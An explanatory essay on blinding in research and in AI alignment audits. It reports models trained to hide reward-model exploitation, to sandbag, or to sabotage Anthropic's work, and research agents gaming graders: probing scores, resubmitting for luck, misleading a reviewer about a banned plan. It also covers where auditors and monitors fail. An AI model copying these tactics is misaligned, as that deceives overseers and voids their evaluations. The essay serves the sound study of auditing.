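Hiding the gene names changed 13 of the 80 places in the rankings (16%), and Claude found every approved target with or without the names. In colorectal cancer, the well-known gene KRAS ranked first under its own name and fifth under a code. Claude justified ranking it first by citing its "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", meaning that drugs against it already exist. That is true, but it wasn't in the data. In glioblastoma, the less famous gene DPP8 had the strongest signal of one type in the dataset, and it ranked ninth under its own name and third under a code.

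Cuccarese also had an LLM choose the 20 most attractive shares from about 500 large American companies. In five comparisons, revealing the ticker symbols changed seven of the 20 choices on average.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the same prompt can give a different ranking each time. Cuccarese ran the prompt for each cancer only once with names and once without. If two runs with names would also have differed in three of 20 places, blinding had no measurable effect on the lists. The share experiment is stronger evidence because revealing the names promoted some of the same companies in four of five comparisons. However, it also lacks a comparison between two runs of the same kind. The KRAS example is the most convincing because the justification itself contains outside knowledge.

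Both versions found all 11 approved targets, so the test could not have shown that blinding helps. The test was also easy, which makes the result less reassuring. An earlier stage of the system had chosen the 100 genes with a formula that Cuccarese had tuned to rank approved targets highly, so the features probably already pointed to those targets.

The codes may not have fully hidden the genes' identities, either. One of the two versions of the blinded KRAS justification in the paper mentions "GTPase domain mutations", a detail not found in the seven features. Claude may have recognised the gene from its numbers.

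The study has a single author and tested one company's models. Cuccarese does not claim that blinded rankings are better, and no experiment has checked which of the differing genes make good targets. Someone choosing a drug project should want to know that KRAS can be drugged. The comparison shows how much of a ranking depends on the names, and the user can then decide whether to accept that influence. Cuccarese advises against blinding when the task is meant to draw on the model's knowledge, as in a literature review. Some names also carry evidence that a code would hide. For example, a drug name ending in "-mab" identifies an antibody.

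### Hiding the result from the analyst

Physicists often can't hide the expected answer, because everyone in the field knows it, so they hide the result instead. An analyst who expects a value of 1 can steer the analysis towards it only if they know whether it currently gives 0.5 or 1.5.

In a search for a particle, physicists first define the signal region, the part of the data where the particle should show up. They hide the data in that region while they decide which collisions to keep, estimate how many unrelated events will look like the particle, and work out the uncertainties. They test these steps on simulations and on data from outside the signal region, then freeze the analysis and look at the hidden data. They freeze it first because a change made after seeing the result could be a response to it. Even honest error-checking can cause bias, since people tend to look for mistakes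 when a number surprises them and stop when it looks right. Teams that measure a single quantity sometimes add a secret constant to it and subtract the constant only when the analysis is final.

*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents follow such a protocol. A person briefly describes the measurement and specifies where the data are. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then plan the analysis, write the code, review one another's work and draft the report. Until the method has passed review, they use artificial data that match the theoretical prediction exactly. Next they analyse a random 10% of the data from the signal region. This can expose a broken fit, but the resulting estimate has roughly three times the statistical uncertainty of one from the full sample. The system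 then stops until a person approves the full analysis, asks for changes or ends the project.

One of the six measurements shows why the freeze is hard to keep. The agents measured how often the Higgs boson decays into two tau particles, relative to the rate the standard theory predicts, so the expected answer was 1. The first fit to the unblinded data gave 0.34 ± 1.20. An agent then noticed that the fit used an arbitrary guess for the size of the largest background, although the agents had already measured that background directly. Replacing the guess with the measurement changed the result to 1.20 ± 1.13.

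The correction was sensible, and Moreno and colleagues report both numbers. But 0.34 was already compatible with 1, given its uncertainty, and the correction came after the agents had seen that result. If the first fit had given 1.0, they might never have found the arbitrary guess. Blind analysis is meant to keep the result from influencing which errors get corrected. When a team finds a real mistake after unblinding, the best it can do is also publish the uncorrected result.

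#### An instruction not to look

The agents had the data files from the start and were kept out of the signal region by a standing instruction to "never access signal region data until explicitly told unblinding is approved". Human collaborations also rely partly on trust, but Moreno and colleagues report that their agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context. One kept using fixed font sizes in its plots after being told not to. An agent could also load the whole dataset for an innocent reason, such as counting events, and print a summary that includes the hidden part.

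Removing access avoids both problems. The physics system already withholds earlier reviewers' comments from one of its reviewers, which receives the physics question and the document under review. The system could likewise keep the signal-region data on a separate server until the person in charge approves their release.

In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude had to work out from the weights of two models, the numbers that define each network, which one had learned to follow a user's suggested answer. The models were randomly labeled X and Y in every run. In one phase, Claude could also run the models on texts of its own, but the tool returned only attention patterns, which show which earlier words a model draws on. It left out the models' replies because they could have given the answer away. Claude also did not see the 200 test prompts that the experimenter used to check its claims.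 Similarly, the sandbox used by Wen and colleagues' agents did not contain the answers to their test questions, so neither study relied on the agent's restraint for blinding.

### What preregistration adds

Preregistration means filing a dated analysis plan before seeing the data. It limits what the analyst can do with the expected answer but does not hide it.

A plan has to be detailed to have this effect. In one version of the immigration experiment, Miao and colleagues told every agent which measures of immigration and welfare support to use. The gap between results under the two beliefs was still similar, because the agents could choose the sample, the adjustments and the statistical model. A fuller plan seems to leave less room for such choices. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team that had studied the referees, and let them depart from it where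 they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, but this test covered only one method and one dataset.

An AI analyst can write its plan as a finished program, which makes the plan more exact than most human ones. The analyst can develop the program on simulated data, then have a separate process run it once on the real data. This combines preregistration with the physicists' freeze, and the analyst has no choices left to make after it sees a result.

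*Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (Ashton, 2026) proposes a written commitment for people who use AI to estimate causal effects. Before making a claim, the user must match the method to the data, check how the data came about, and state what result would count against the hypothesis. Ashton has not tested the proposal and considers it necessary but not sufficient. If a user asks an AI assistant whether the data meet a method's assumptions, the assistant may say yes because the user seems to want that answer.

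#### Data that already exist

A preregistered plan proves little if the data were available before it was registered. Each agent in Miao and colleagues' experiment took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. For about $170, someone could run 100 agents on a public dataset, find an analysis that gives the desired result, and then preregister it. Even if the user has never opened the file, the model may recall published results from the dataset, as some agents in the referee study did.

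Miao and colleagues suggest a check that does not depend on the analyst's honesty. They had agents with positive, negative and neutral beliefs generate thousands of analyses, kept the 4,392 that passed review, and compared a reported result with them. Their "m-value" is twice the share of these analyses whose results are at least as extreme as the reported one in the same direction. A value below 0.05 means that the result is among the most extreme 5%. Of 897 analyses by the human immigration teams, 13.5% fell in that range. A low value is a reason to ask why the analyst chose that path, but the result could still be correct, since the most careful analysis may be unusual and the comparison set depends on which analyses AI agents tend to produce.

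#### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Sometimes an LLM's answers are the data, as when it sorts thousands of texts and a researcher counts the results. The researcher can then try different prompts until the count comes out as hoped. Preregistering the final prompt doesn't prevent this, because the researcher can test prompts on the model before registering one.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers commit to running their study on a model that has not been released yet. The researcher chooses the prompt and settings using current models, preregisters them with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs the study on the first qualifying model released. In the paper's sample of releases from four companies, the average wait would have been about two weeks.

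The researchers tested the idea on two tasks where the right answer was no effect. In one, models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, which the researchers assumed people had written. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which day in each pair had fewer calories. The later day had fewer about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a false effect when a model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.

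Most false effects disappeared with the next model (17 of 23 in the first task and 32 of 44 in the second). Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own study, in which seven combinations produced a false effect on the last model released before the filing date and only one did so on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards.

The diary result is weaker than it looks because a model can easily reach the 53% threshold by chance. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs would reach it about 31% of the time, so a second random guesser would fail to reproduce about 69% of the first one's false effects, which is close to the observed 73%. The review task gives better evidence that models make different mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 11 to 13% of the reviews AI-written when it received them in batches of ten, while the next models to give valid answers called none AI-written.

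This protocol suits AI graders, since a developer could otherwise adjust a grading prompt until the new system beats the old one. It adds much less when an AI analyst's plan is a finished program that doesn't call a model, because the program will produce the same number whichever model runs it.

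## How auditors are blinded when they search for planted behaviours

An auditor of a newly trained model usually has no known answer to check the verdict against. If the audit finds nothing, the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed something. Researchers address this with auditing games, in which a red team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and a blue team investigates the model without knowing what the red team did. The organisers then compare the blue team's report with the truth. The blue team has to be blinded because, if it knew the answer beforehand, its success would not show that its methods work.

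### Four teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a 2025 game that later work has copied. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI that scores the chatbot's replies by imitating human ratings. The red team invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. The red team also trained it never to admit this.

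Four blue teams received the model and knew that something was wrong with it, but an information barrier kept them from learning how the red team had trained it. Three of them also received a representative sample of the training data. After a period of free investigation, the organisers told every team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and a list of other behaviours with the same cause. This resembles sequential unmasking, because each team made its first observations without the hint. The red team then graded the reports.

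The three teams with training data succeeded, and the fourth failed. The successful teams found the few documents that described the reward-model errors, and could then read the full list in them or ask the model for it. The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes.

Anthropic calls access to the data crucial, which fits how the three teams won. The three-to-one score adds little evidence for this, because if all four teams had been equally likely to fail and exactly one did, there would have been a one-in-four chance that it was the team without data. Anthropic also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and notes that a real model's faults may not come from a small set of documents that explains them.

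### What researchers can learn once they know the answer

After the game, researchers who knew the answer tested eight auditing techniques on the same model. This unblinded study helped explain why a technique had worked. The fastest team had used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and used the features that became active to find the documents. An ordinary search of the training data for text similar to that sentence found the documents just as well, so the team's success was weaker evidence of extracting a secret from the model than it first seemed.

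The follow-up also found a case where the search failed. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, searching the data using the recipe as the query returned only other recipes. The autoencoder showed active features for reward-model errors as well as cooking, and switching the reward-model error features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. This is good evidence about the mechanism but weaker evidence that a blind auditor would have found it, because the researchers already knew which active features mattered.

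Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download. They examined the 20 most active autoencoder features and found one that responded to the planted errors of adding needless decimal places, recommending films and urging people to vote. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text. Someone who knows the list of errors can see what the feature has in common with them, but a blind auditor might well dismiss it as a chemistry feature. The researchers did not run an auditing game, so they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped an auditor.

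The replication also casts doubt on two techniques that had worked on the original model. Having that model write the user's next message revealed information about reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a third-person sentence about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. On the new model, both rates were close to zero.

### From human teams to AI investigators

Unlike a person, an AI investigator can play the same game many times, because each audit can start in a new session. This lets researchers change one tool at a time. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, single AI agents won the 2025 game 13% of the time and tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. A system that ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings won 42% of the time.

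The people who built these agents knew the answers that were hidden from the agents. Anthropic used the same game to develop and test the agents, and acknowledges that this may make the results unrepresentative despite its precautions. A designer who knows that the answer lies in the training data can give the agent a good tool for searching that data, and the agent will do better without ever being shown the answer.

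*AuditBench*, published in February 2026, runs the test on 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited every model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

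| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Audits that named the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote many passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that set up many conversations in which the target wrote the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model that wrote many questions together with the opening words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
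| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 conversations from Petri, the automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A tool that altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tool's lead came from its results on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, where it succeeded in more than 80% of audits. On models trained with example conversations and the stronger of the two concealment methods, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

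The Petri result shows how a suggestion can narrow a search. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which the others hardly ever raised. The summaries helped when they suggested the right behaviour. Investigators with summaries identified the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for those with chat alone. But they identified a concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60 for those with chat alone.

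### What the investigator already knows

The *AuditBench* investigator is told that its target has a planted behaviour, and an automatic message reminds it of this throughout the audit. Its instructions tell it to look for a reproducible pattern that would matter in real use, and rule out ordinary refusals and garbled text. So the investigator only has to name a fault, without deciding whether the model has one.

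The auditor also has ten guesses, and the instructions encourage it to use most of them, with no penalty if nine are wrong. This is a reasonable way to measure how well a tool supports a search, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to release a model, because developers would soon stop listening to a real auditor who made ten accusations about every model.

Allowing ten guesses matters even more if the investigator has seen the list of behaviours. It could name ten of the 14 without talking to the model and, if the classifier accepted its wording, succeed 71% of the time, more often than with any tool in the table. Models trained after *AuditBench* came out may have been trained on the list, so a result means little without a check on the investigator's training cutoff. A useful baseline would be the investigator's success rate when it makes ten guesses without talking to the model.

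### Tools tuned on known behaviours

Like the builders of the earlier agents, Sheshadri and colleagues had to choose what to filter out of an autoencoder's output, because it produces far too much for an investigator to read. They chose the filter settings by checking which ones produced output that pointed to the true behaviour. To limit the effect of using the answers in this way, they did this on only 12 of the 56 models. These models had six of the 14 behaviours, each planted in both ways, with the weaker concealment training.

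The split only partly solves the problem, because the success rates in the table average over all 56 models, including the 12 used for tuning. But even if the best tool succeeded in every audit of those 12, it would still have had to succeed in 46.5% of audits of the other 44 to average 58.0% overall. Chat alone can have reached at most 45.2% on those 44, and only if it failed every audit of the tuning models. So the best tool beat chat on the other 44, though perhaps not by much.

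Of those 44 models, 12 have the same six behaviours with stronger concealment training. Only the other 32 have behaviours that weren't used in the tuning. The overall averages don't separate out these 32, but the paper's results for each model allow a direct comparison.

Two of its case studies show why the distinction matters. Adding the autoencoder raised the number of successful audits from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16 on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, but that model was among the 12 used for tuning. The second case, a habit of praising Anthropic researchers, is better evidence that a tool can help a blind auditor, because the habit was not in the tuning set. Investigators with chat alone rarely found it, but those whose helper model had the target write user messages found it in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another. The target kept writing messages from users who said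 they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the idea of comparing how the target treated people from different laboratories.

### A judge that knows the answer

In *AuditBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 needs a description of the true behaviour to grade the ten predictions. A grader told that a model secretly promotes itself may accept a prediction as vague as "the model is biased". The grading instructions therefore require a prediction to capture the core of the behaviour and rule out general observations.

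Evidence also looks clearer to someone who already knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues had a classifier that knew the planted behaviour judge whether a tool's output would help a blind auditor. They found that auditors often failed to predict the behaviour correctly even when the classifier rated the evidence as good. For example, one model grew steadily more excitable during a conversation, and the Petri summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy.

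It is therefore safer to have a blind auditor state what it thinks the behaviour is, and an informed judge only mark that statement. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) used this arrangement in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* to check a result from an informed judge. They had trained "student" models on the replies of *AuditBench* models, and the judge, which knew each planted behaviour, found that the students confessed more often than the originals. The blind auditor tested whether the confessions were clear enough to help someone who didn't know what to look for.

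Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as the blind auditor, read three randomly chosen answers from a model and either described the hidden behaviour or concluded that there was none. It had no list of candidate behaviours. A separate judge then compared its description with the truth. With the most forceful prompt for a confession, the auditor identified at least the topic of the behaviour 78% of the time for the students and 38% for the originals. The extra confessions therefore contained information that a blind reader could use, although identifying the topic is an easier standard than the one in *AuditBench*.

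Prasanna and colleagues also checked how often the informed judge found a confession when there was nothing to confess. They repeated the procedure with an original model that had no planted behaviour, and had the judge compare the student's answers with each of the 14 behaviours. For 12 behaviours, the judge found a confession in at most 1.5% of answers. For the other two, self-promotion and a secret wish for users to become attached, it found one in 16.5%.

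Most of this came from the prompt. When pressed to name a goal, the clean student often made one up about increasing user engagement or promoting its fictional developer, and the judge counted these as partial matches. Before this training, the student's answers already matched the two behaviours 9% and 6.5% of the time. The 16.5% figures are also the highest of 35 measurements taken during training, so they probably overstate the usual rate. Students that had these behaviours scored 97% and 100%, so the false matches don't threaten the main result, but they would matter a great deal for an auditor who treated a 15% confession rate as proof of a hidden goal.

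### Models with nothing to find

All 56 *AuditBench* models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often its investigator would wrongly report one in a clean model. The 2025 game had the same limitation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, did include clean models in a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the red team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give them odd habits to attract suspicion.

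The rules barred the blue team from learning how the red team had trained the models or trying to work out which public models they came from. Members had to report any accidental exposure to such information. They also couldn't compare the five models with one another, since a real auditor would often have only one, but they could compare each with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model they knew to be honest. A practice game beforehand tested the information barriers for gaps.

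The blue team then rated its confidence that each model was sandbagging. In the first phase, it could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it could also train the models, but it started this phase without being told how well it had done in the first.

| Model | What the red team had done | Confidence in sandbagging, phase one | Confidence in sandbagging, phase two |
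|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Made it underperform on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Made it underperform on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The team judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Clearing all five without examining them would have been correct for three. In the first phase, the team wrote that Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, was the only model fit for release. If the game had included only the sandbaggers, the team would have scored one out of two in each phase, and nobody would have learned that it also suspected every honest model in the first phase.

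The most revealing case is Yew, a copy of the team's honest reference model, Llama 3.1 8B, with extra layers that only increased its apparent size. The team was 95% sure that Yew was sandbagging. The apparent size probably acted as a false label, because a model that large should score higher on tests.

Taylor and colleagues tried more techniques after the game, when everyone knew the answers. Some looked promising, but the researchers don't treat this as strong evidence that the blue team could have won. The team had 160 working hours in the first phase and 80 in the second, and had to choose its methods without knowing which would distinguish models with the planted behaviour from those without it. The study is also too small to give reliable error rates, as it had one blue team and ten models, including those in the practice game.

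#### Measuring false alarms

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) reports error rates for an AI auditor that had to tell harmful from harmless fine-tuning, the further training that customers give a model. With all its tools, and a threshold that raised a false alarm on 1% of harmless cases, the auditor caught 56.2% of the harmful ones. With no false alarms allowed, it caught 6.2% with all its tools and 45.3% with a smaller set, so adding tools can make an auditor worse when false alarms must be avoided. An auditor that could only question the models caught almost nothing at either threshold.

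Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be a burden when most models are harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs are harmful. The auditor with all its tools would catch about 56 of them and also flag 99 harmless ones, so nearly two thirds of its alarms would be false. This calculation can't be done for *AuditBench* because every model in it has a planted behaviour.

### Blind tests of a laboratory's own audit

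Anthropic audits its models before release and cites the audits as evidence that the models are unlikely to sabotage the company's work. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this process with a blind game, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and added two versions without that training. They then audited all five with Petri, using its usual production settings, and collected about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who reviews the evidence in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

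Bowman classified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence that each of the three saboteurs was guilty and less than 50% for the two benign models. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, or one time in ten if the guesser knew there were three saboteurs. The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, but it comes from a single auditor, and the saboteurs were easy to catch. They had not been trained to hide from an audit, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

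The automated part did worse on its own. Its overall report and average scores exposed only the most blatant saboteur. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged sabotage correctly, but this evidence was lost when the system averaged results across thousands of transcripts, many of which showed unrelated misbehaviour. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

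The choice of benign models made a large difference. Both came from the same specially trained version of Claude as the saboteurs, and both misbehaved more than the commercial Claude model of the time. One gave a false report when it was supposed to be monitoring another system. Treutlein and colleagues note that if the benign models had behaved as well as the commercial one, the average scores would have identified all three saboteurs. But those scores would have reflected the side effects of extra training as well as sabotage.

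A clean control should therefore go through the same kind of training as the altered models, but without the planted behaviour. In *AuditBench*, a bug in one concealment method taught many models to add an invented user message to the end of their replies. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed this when checking the investigator's transcripts, then retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. If they had mixed untouched models into the original set, an investigator could have identified many of the altered ones by the invented messages alone.

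Success in such a game also doesn't show an audit's sensitivity to subtler faults, meaning the share of them it would catch. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, its main disagreement with the company was about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. A real audit has no answer key, and the auditor knows which company's model is under review. The blind game tests whether the method can work, but it doesn't blind the people who later apply that method to a model their employer wants to release.

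Routine audits also depend on judges that decide which transcripts count. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an automated auditor ran 320 audits of each model, in which the model had a chance to weaken a control over itself. A judge model scored the transcripts, but it also discarded those in which the audited model seemed to realise that it was being tested, the set-up was invalid or the evidence was missing. Bias could enter when transcripts are discarded, before any scoring. Suppose 32 of 320 audits contain a violation, a rate of 10%. A judge biased towards a familiar model could discard 16 of those 32 as invalid and report 16 violations in 304 audits, or 5.3%, even if it scored every remaining transcript correctly. Anyone who hides the model's name from the judge during scoring should also hide it when the judge decides which transcripts to discard.

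## How hidden labels leak to AI systems

A developer can often blind a grader by leaving one line out of its prompt. An automated researcher is harder to blind because it works for days, runs its own programs and needs scores to test its ideas. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues reported that they removed every correct answer from their agents' workspace, but the agents found several ways around this.

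### A workspace without answers

The agents' task, training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher, stands in for a future problem in which people will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model judges a set of examples, with many mistakes, and the strong model learns from those judgements. Wen and colleagues measured success as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

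*performance gap recovered = (accuracy with the method − weak model's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy after training on correct answers − weak model's accuracy)*

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of test questions right, and the strong model would get 80% if it trained on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap.

Every question had two possible answers. The agents had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred in one dataset, whether a solution to a maths problem was correct in another, and whether a program was correct in a third. They could read the questions, and a remote service returned the performance gap recovered for each set of predictions. The researchers also tried to remove patterns that could reveal the answers. For example, they made correct and incorrect programs equally common at every level of difficulty, so that an agent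 could not do better by guessing that the hard ones were wrong.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the chat data for five days and reached 0.97. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23.

### Shortcuts around the missing answers

On the maths data, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. A problem has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so if four of ten solutions give 12 and the other six each give a different answer, 12 is probably correct. An agent that counts answers can score well without using the weak model's judgements or the strong model's abilities, so its score doesn't measure how well the training method works.

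The programs' writing style revealed their labels. Wen and colleagues collected programs from several models so that no single model's style would bias the data. An agent sorted the programs by the model that seemed to have written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. Suppose half of the programs come from a model that is right 70% of the time and half from one that is right 30% of the time. Half of the programs are correct, but an agent that judges only by style will label 70% of them accurately. The researchers could have prevented this by balancing the labels within each model's programs, as they did for difficulty.

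Agents also wrote test cases and ran the programs to see whether they worked. This is a sensible way to check code, but the experiment was meant to measure how well a strong model learns from a weak one. NIST, the US standards agency, argued in 2025 that a measurement becomes invalid when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that intent. By this standard, running the programs invalidates the experiment's result even if no instruction forbade it.

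The scoring service created another problem because agents could use it as often as they liked. In the extreme case, an agent used the test set for tuning by training many copies of a model from different random starting points, keeping the copy with the best test score and using it to train the next generation. The scores also revealed the correct labels of some individual test questions.

Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and still took the same shortcuts.

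None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts, and new ones appeared when they patched the environment. Testing on a different kind of question did not expose the problem either, because methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data also did well on the separate test sets of competition maths problems and harder coding tasks. In maths, this is presumably because the most common answer is often right in competition problems too.

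Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing an agent's methods on entirely new datasets. They tested two methods from the chat data this way, allowing only the settings to change. Both worked on maths, but only the best method also worked on code. When they tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which could be chance.

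The 0.97 is probably too high, by an unknown amount, because the agents had tuned their methods on the same test set used to measure it. The best method's success on two other datasets is stronger evidence that the agents found something useful.

### Submitting a model instead of predictions

The successor study of August 2026, in which agents trained faults such as deception out of small models, prevented several of these leaks. Chen and colleagues had each agent submit a trained model, which the evaluator ran on test items the agent never saw. The agent therefore couldn't count the answers in the test set or sort its items by style. Before training began, a monitor model read the agent's code and rejected any method that used benchmark data.

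After the runs, another monitor searched the agents' records, including their written reasoning, for signs of cheating. Chen and colleagues excluded the 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) that it flagged, some for more than one reason. In 26, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it had built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked.

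The imitation cases show that a benchmark's name can leak what the benchmark tests. The agents had seen no examples from the benchmarks, yet one planned to describe its formatting checks as generic "rather than mirrors of ifeval's specific taxonomy". IFEval is a public test of instruction-following, so the agent could have learned its categories in training or looked them up online.

The April study gives no comparable rate, so the 2.4% doesn't show how much the new design helped. That rate may also be too low. Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed the suspected cases, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

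Even with the cheats excluded, the best method for each fault was the highest scorer of roughly 150, so its score is partly luck, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The top method still beat the untrained model for all ten faults on the benchmark they had kept hidden from the agents. They then used that benchmark to choose which methods to test further, so it became a tuning set for that choice. For the final test they relied on Petri audits, whose results they had not used to select the methods.

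### How much information a score carries

A score on 1,000 questions can take 1,001 values, from 0 to 1,000 correct, so it carries at most log₂(1,001), or about 10 bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The score usually carries less than 10 bits. For example, if the predictions are random guesses, most scores fall close to 500 and the average information is about 6 bits.

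The correct answers to 1,000 unrelated questions with two possible answers each amount to 1,000 bits, so it would take at least 100 scores to determine them all. But an agent can overfit long before it knows all the answers, meaning that its method does better on this test than it would on new questions.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how feedback weakens a test. Let *p* be the chance that the test is wrong by more than some margin about a method chosen in advance. After *k* bits of feedback, an agent can have seen at most 2ᵏ different sets of results, and each could lead it to a different next method. The chance that the test is wrong about that next method is therefore at most:

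*2ᵏ × p*

For a test with 10,000 questions and a margin of five percentage points, a standard formula gives an upper bound on *p* of less than 4 in 10²². Each exact score carries up to 13.3 bits, so the bound rises to about 4% after five scores. After six it is above 100% and guarantees nothing. If the service had answered only yes or no, the agent could have had 66 answers before the bound reached 3%. On a test with 1,000 questions, a single exact score pushes the bound above 100%.

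*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) notes that reusing a benchmark often causes less overfitting than the worst case the theory allows. Still, by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

An agent can also collect many scores quickly by writing a program that calls the grader repeatedly. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a GLM-5.2 agent that had to classify network traffic. Its program called the grader 128 times with different cut-off values and kept the values that gave the highest accuracy on the hidden test. An automated judge still marked the result as valid.

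### Two ways to release less

The *reusable holdout*, which Dwork and colleagues propose, gives an agent detailed feedback only when its method has overfitted. The agent can use the training data freely, but can reach the holdout data only through a service that works as follows:

1. The agent submits a method, and the service measures its accuracy on both the training data and the holdout data.
2. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, such as four percentage points, the service returns the training accuracy. The agent could have calculated this itself, so it learns only that the method holds up.
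3. If they differ by more, the service returns the holdout accuracy with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the service stops answering.

The service also adds noise to the threshold, so an agent can't learn much from results that fall just above or below it.

Dwork and colleagues tested this on 10,000 variables of random noise with labels assigned by chance, so no method's true accuracy could exceed 50%. A simulated analyst kept variables that correlated with the labels in both the training and holdout data, then combined 500 of them. The resulting classifier was more than 63% accurate on both datasets but no better than guessing on fresh data. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true accuracy. In a second experiment, where 20 variables did contain a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier.

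The mathematical guarantee needs far more data than most AI benchmarks have. The main theorem requires about 7 million holdout items per unit of budget to keep 1,000 answers within five percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. Chen and colleagues' benchmarks had about 200 items each. The noise experiment used 10,000 items and looser settings than the proof requires, so it supports the method as a rule of thumb. The method also wouldn't fit the April study directly, because that study's agents were not supposed to know the correct answers to the training data either.

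*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a scoring method for machine-learning contests, where entrants submit predictions and see their scores on a leaderboard. The method doesn't need a training score. It releases a new score only if that score beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of one point and a best score of 70%, a submission that scores 70.6% is reported as 70%, while one that scores 71.4% is reported as 71%. With this margin, the reported score can rise at most 100 times, however many submissions the entrant makes. Retraining a model from a new random start often changes its score by less than the margin, so picking lucky copies helps much less.

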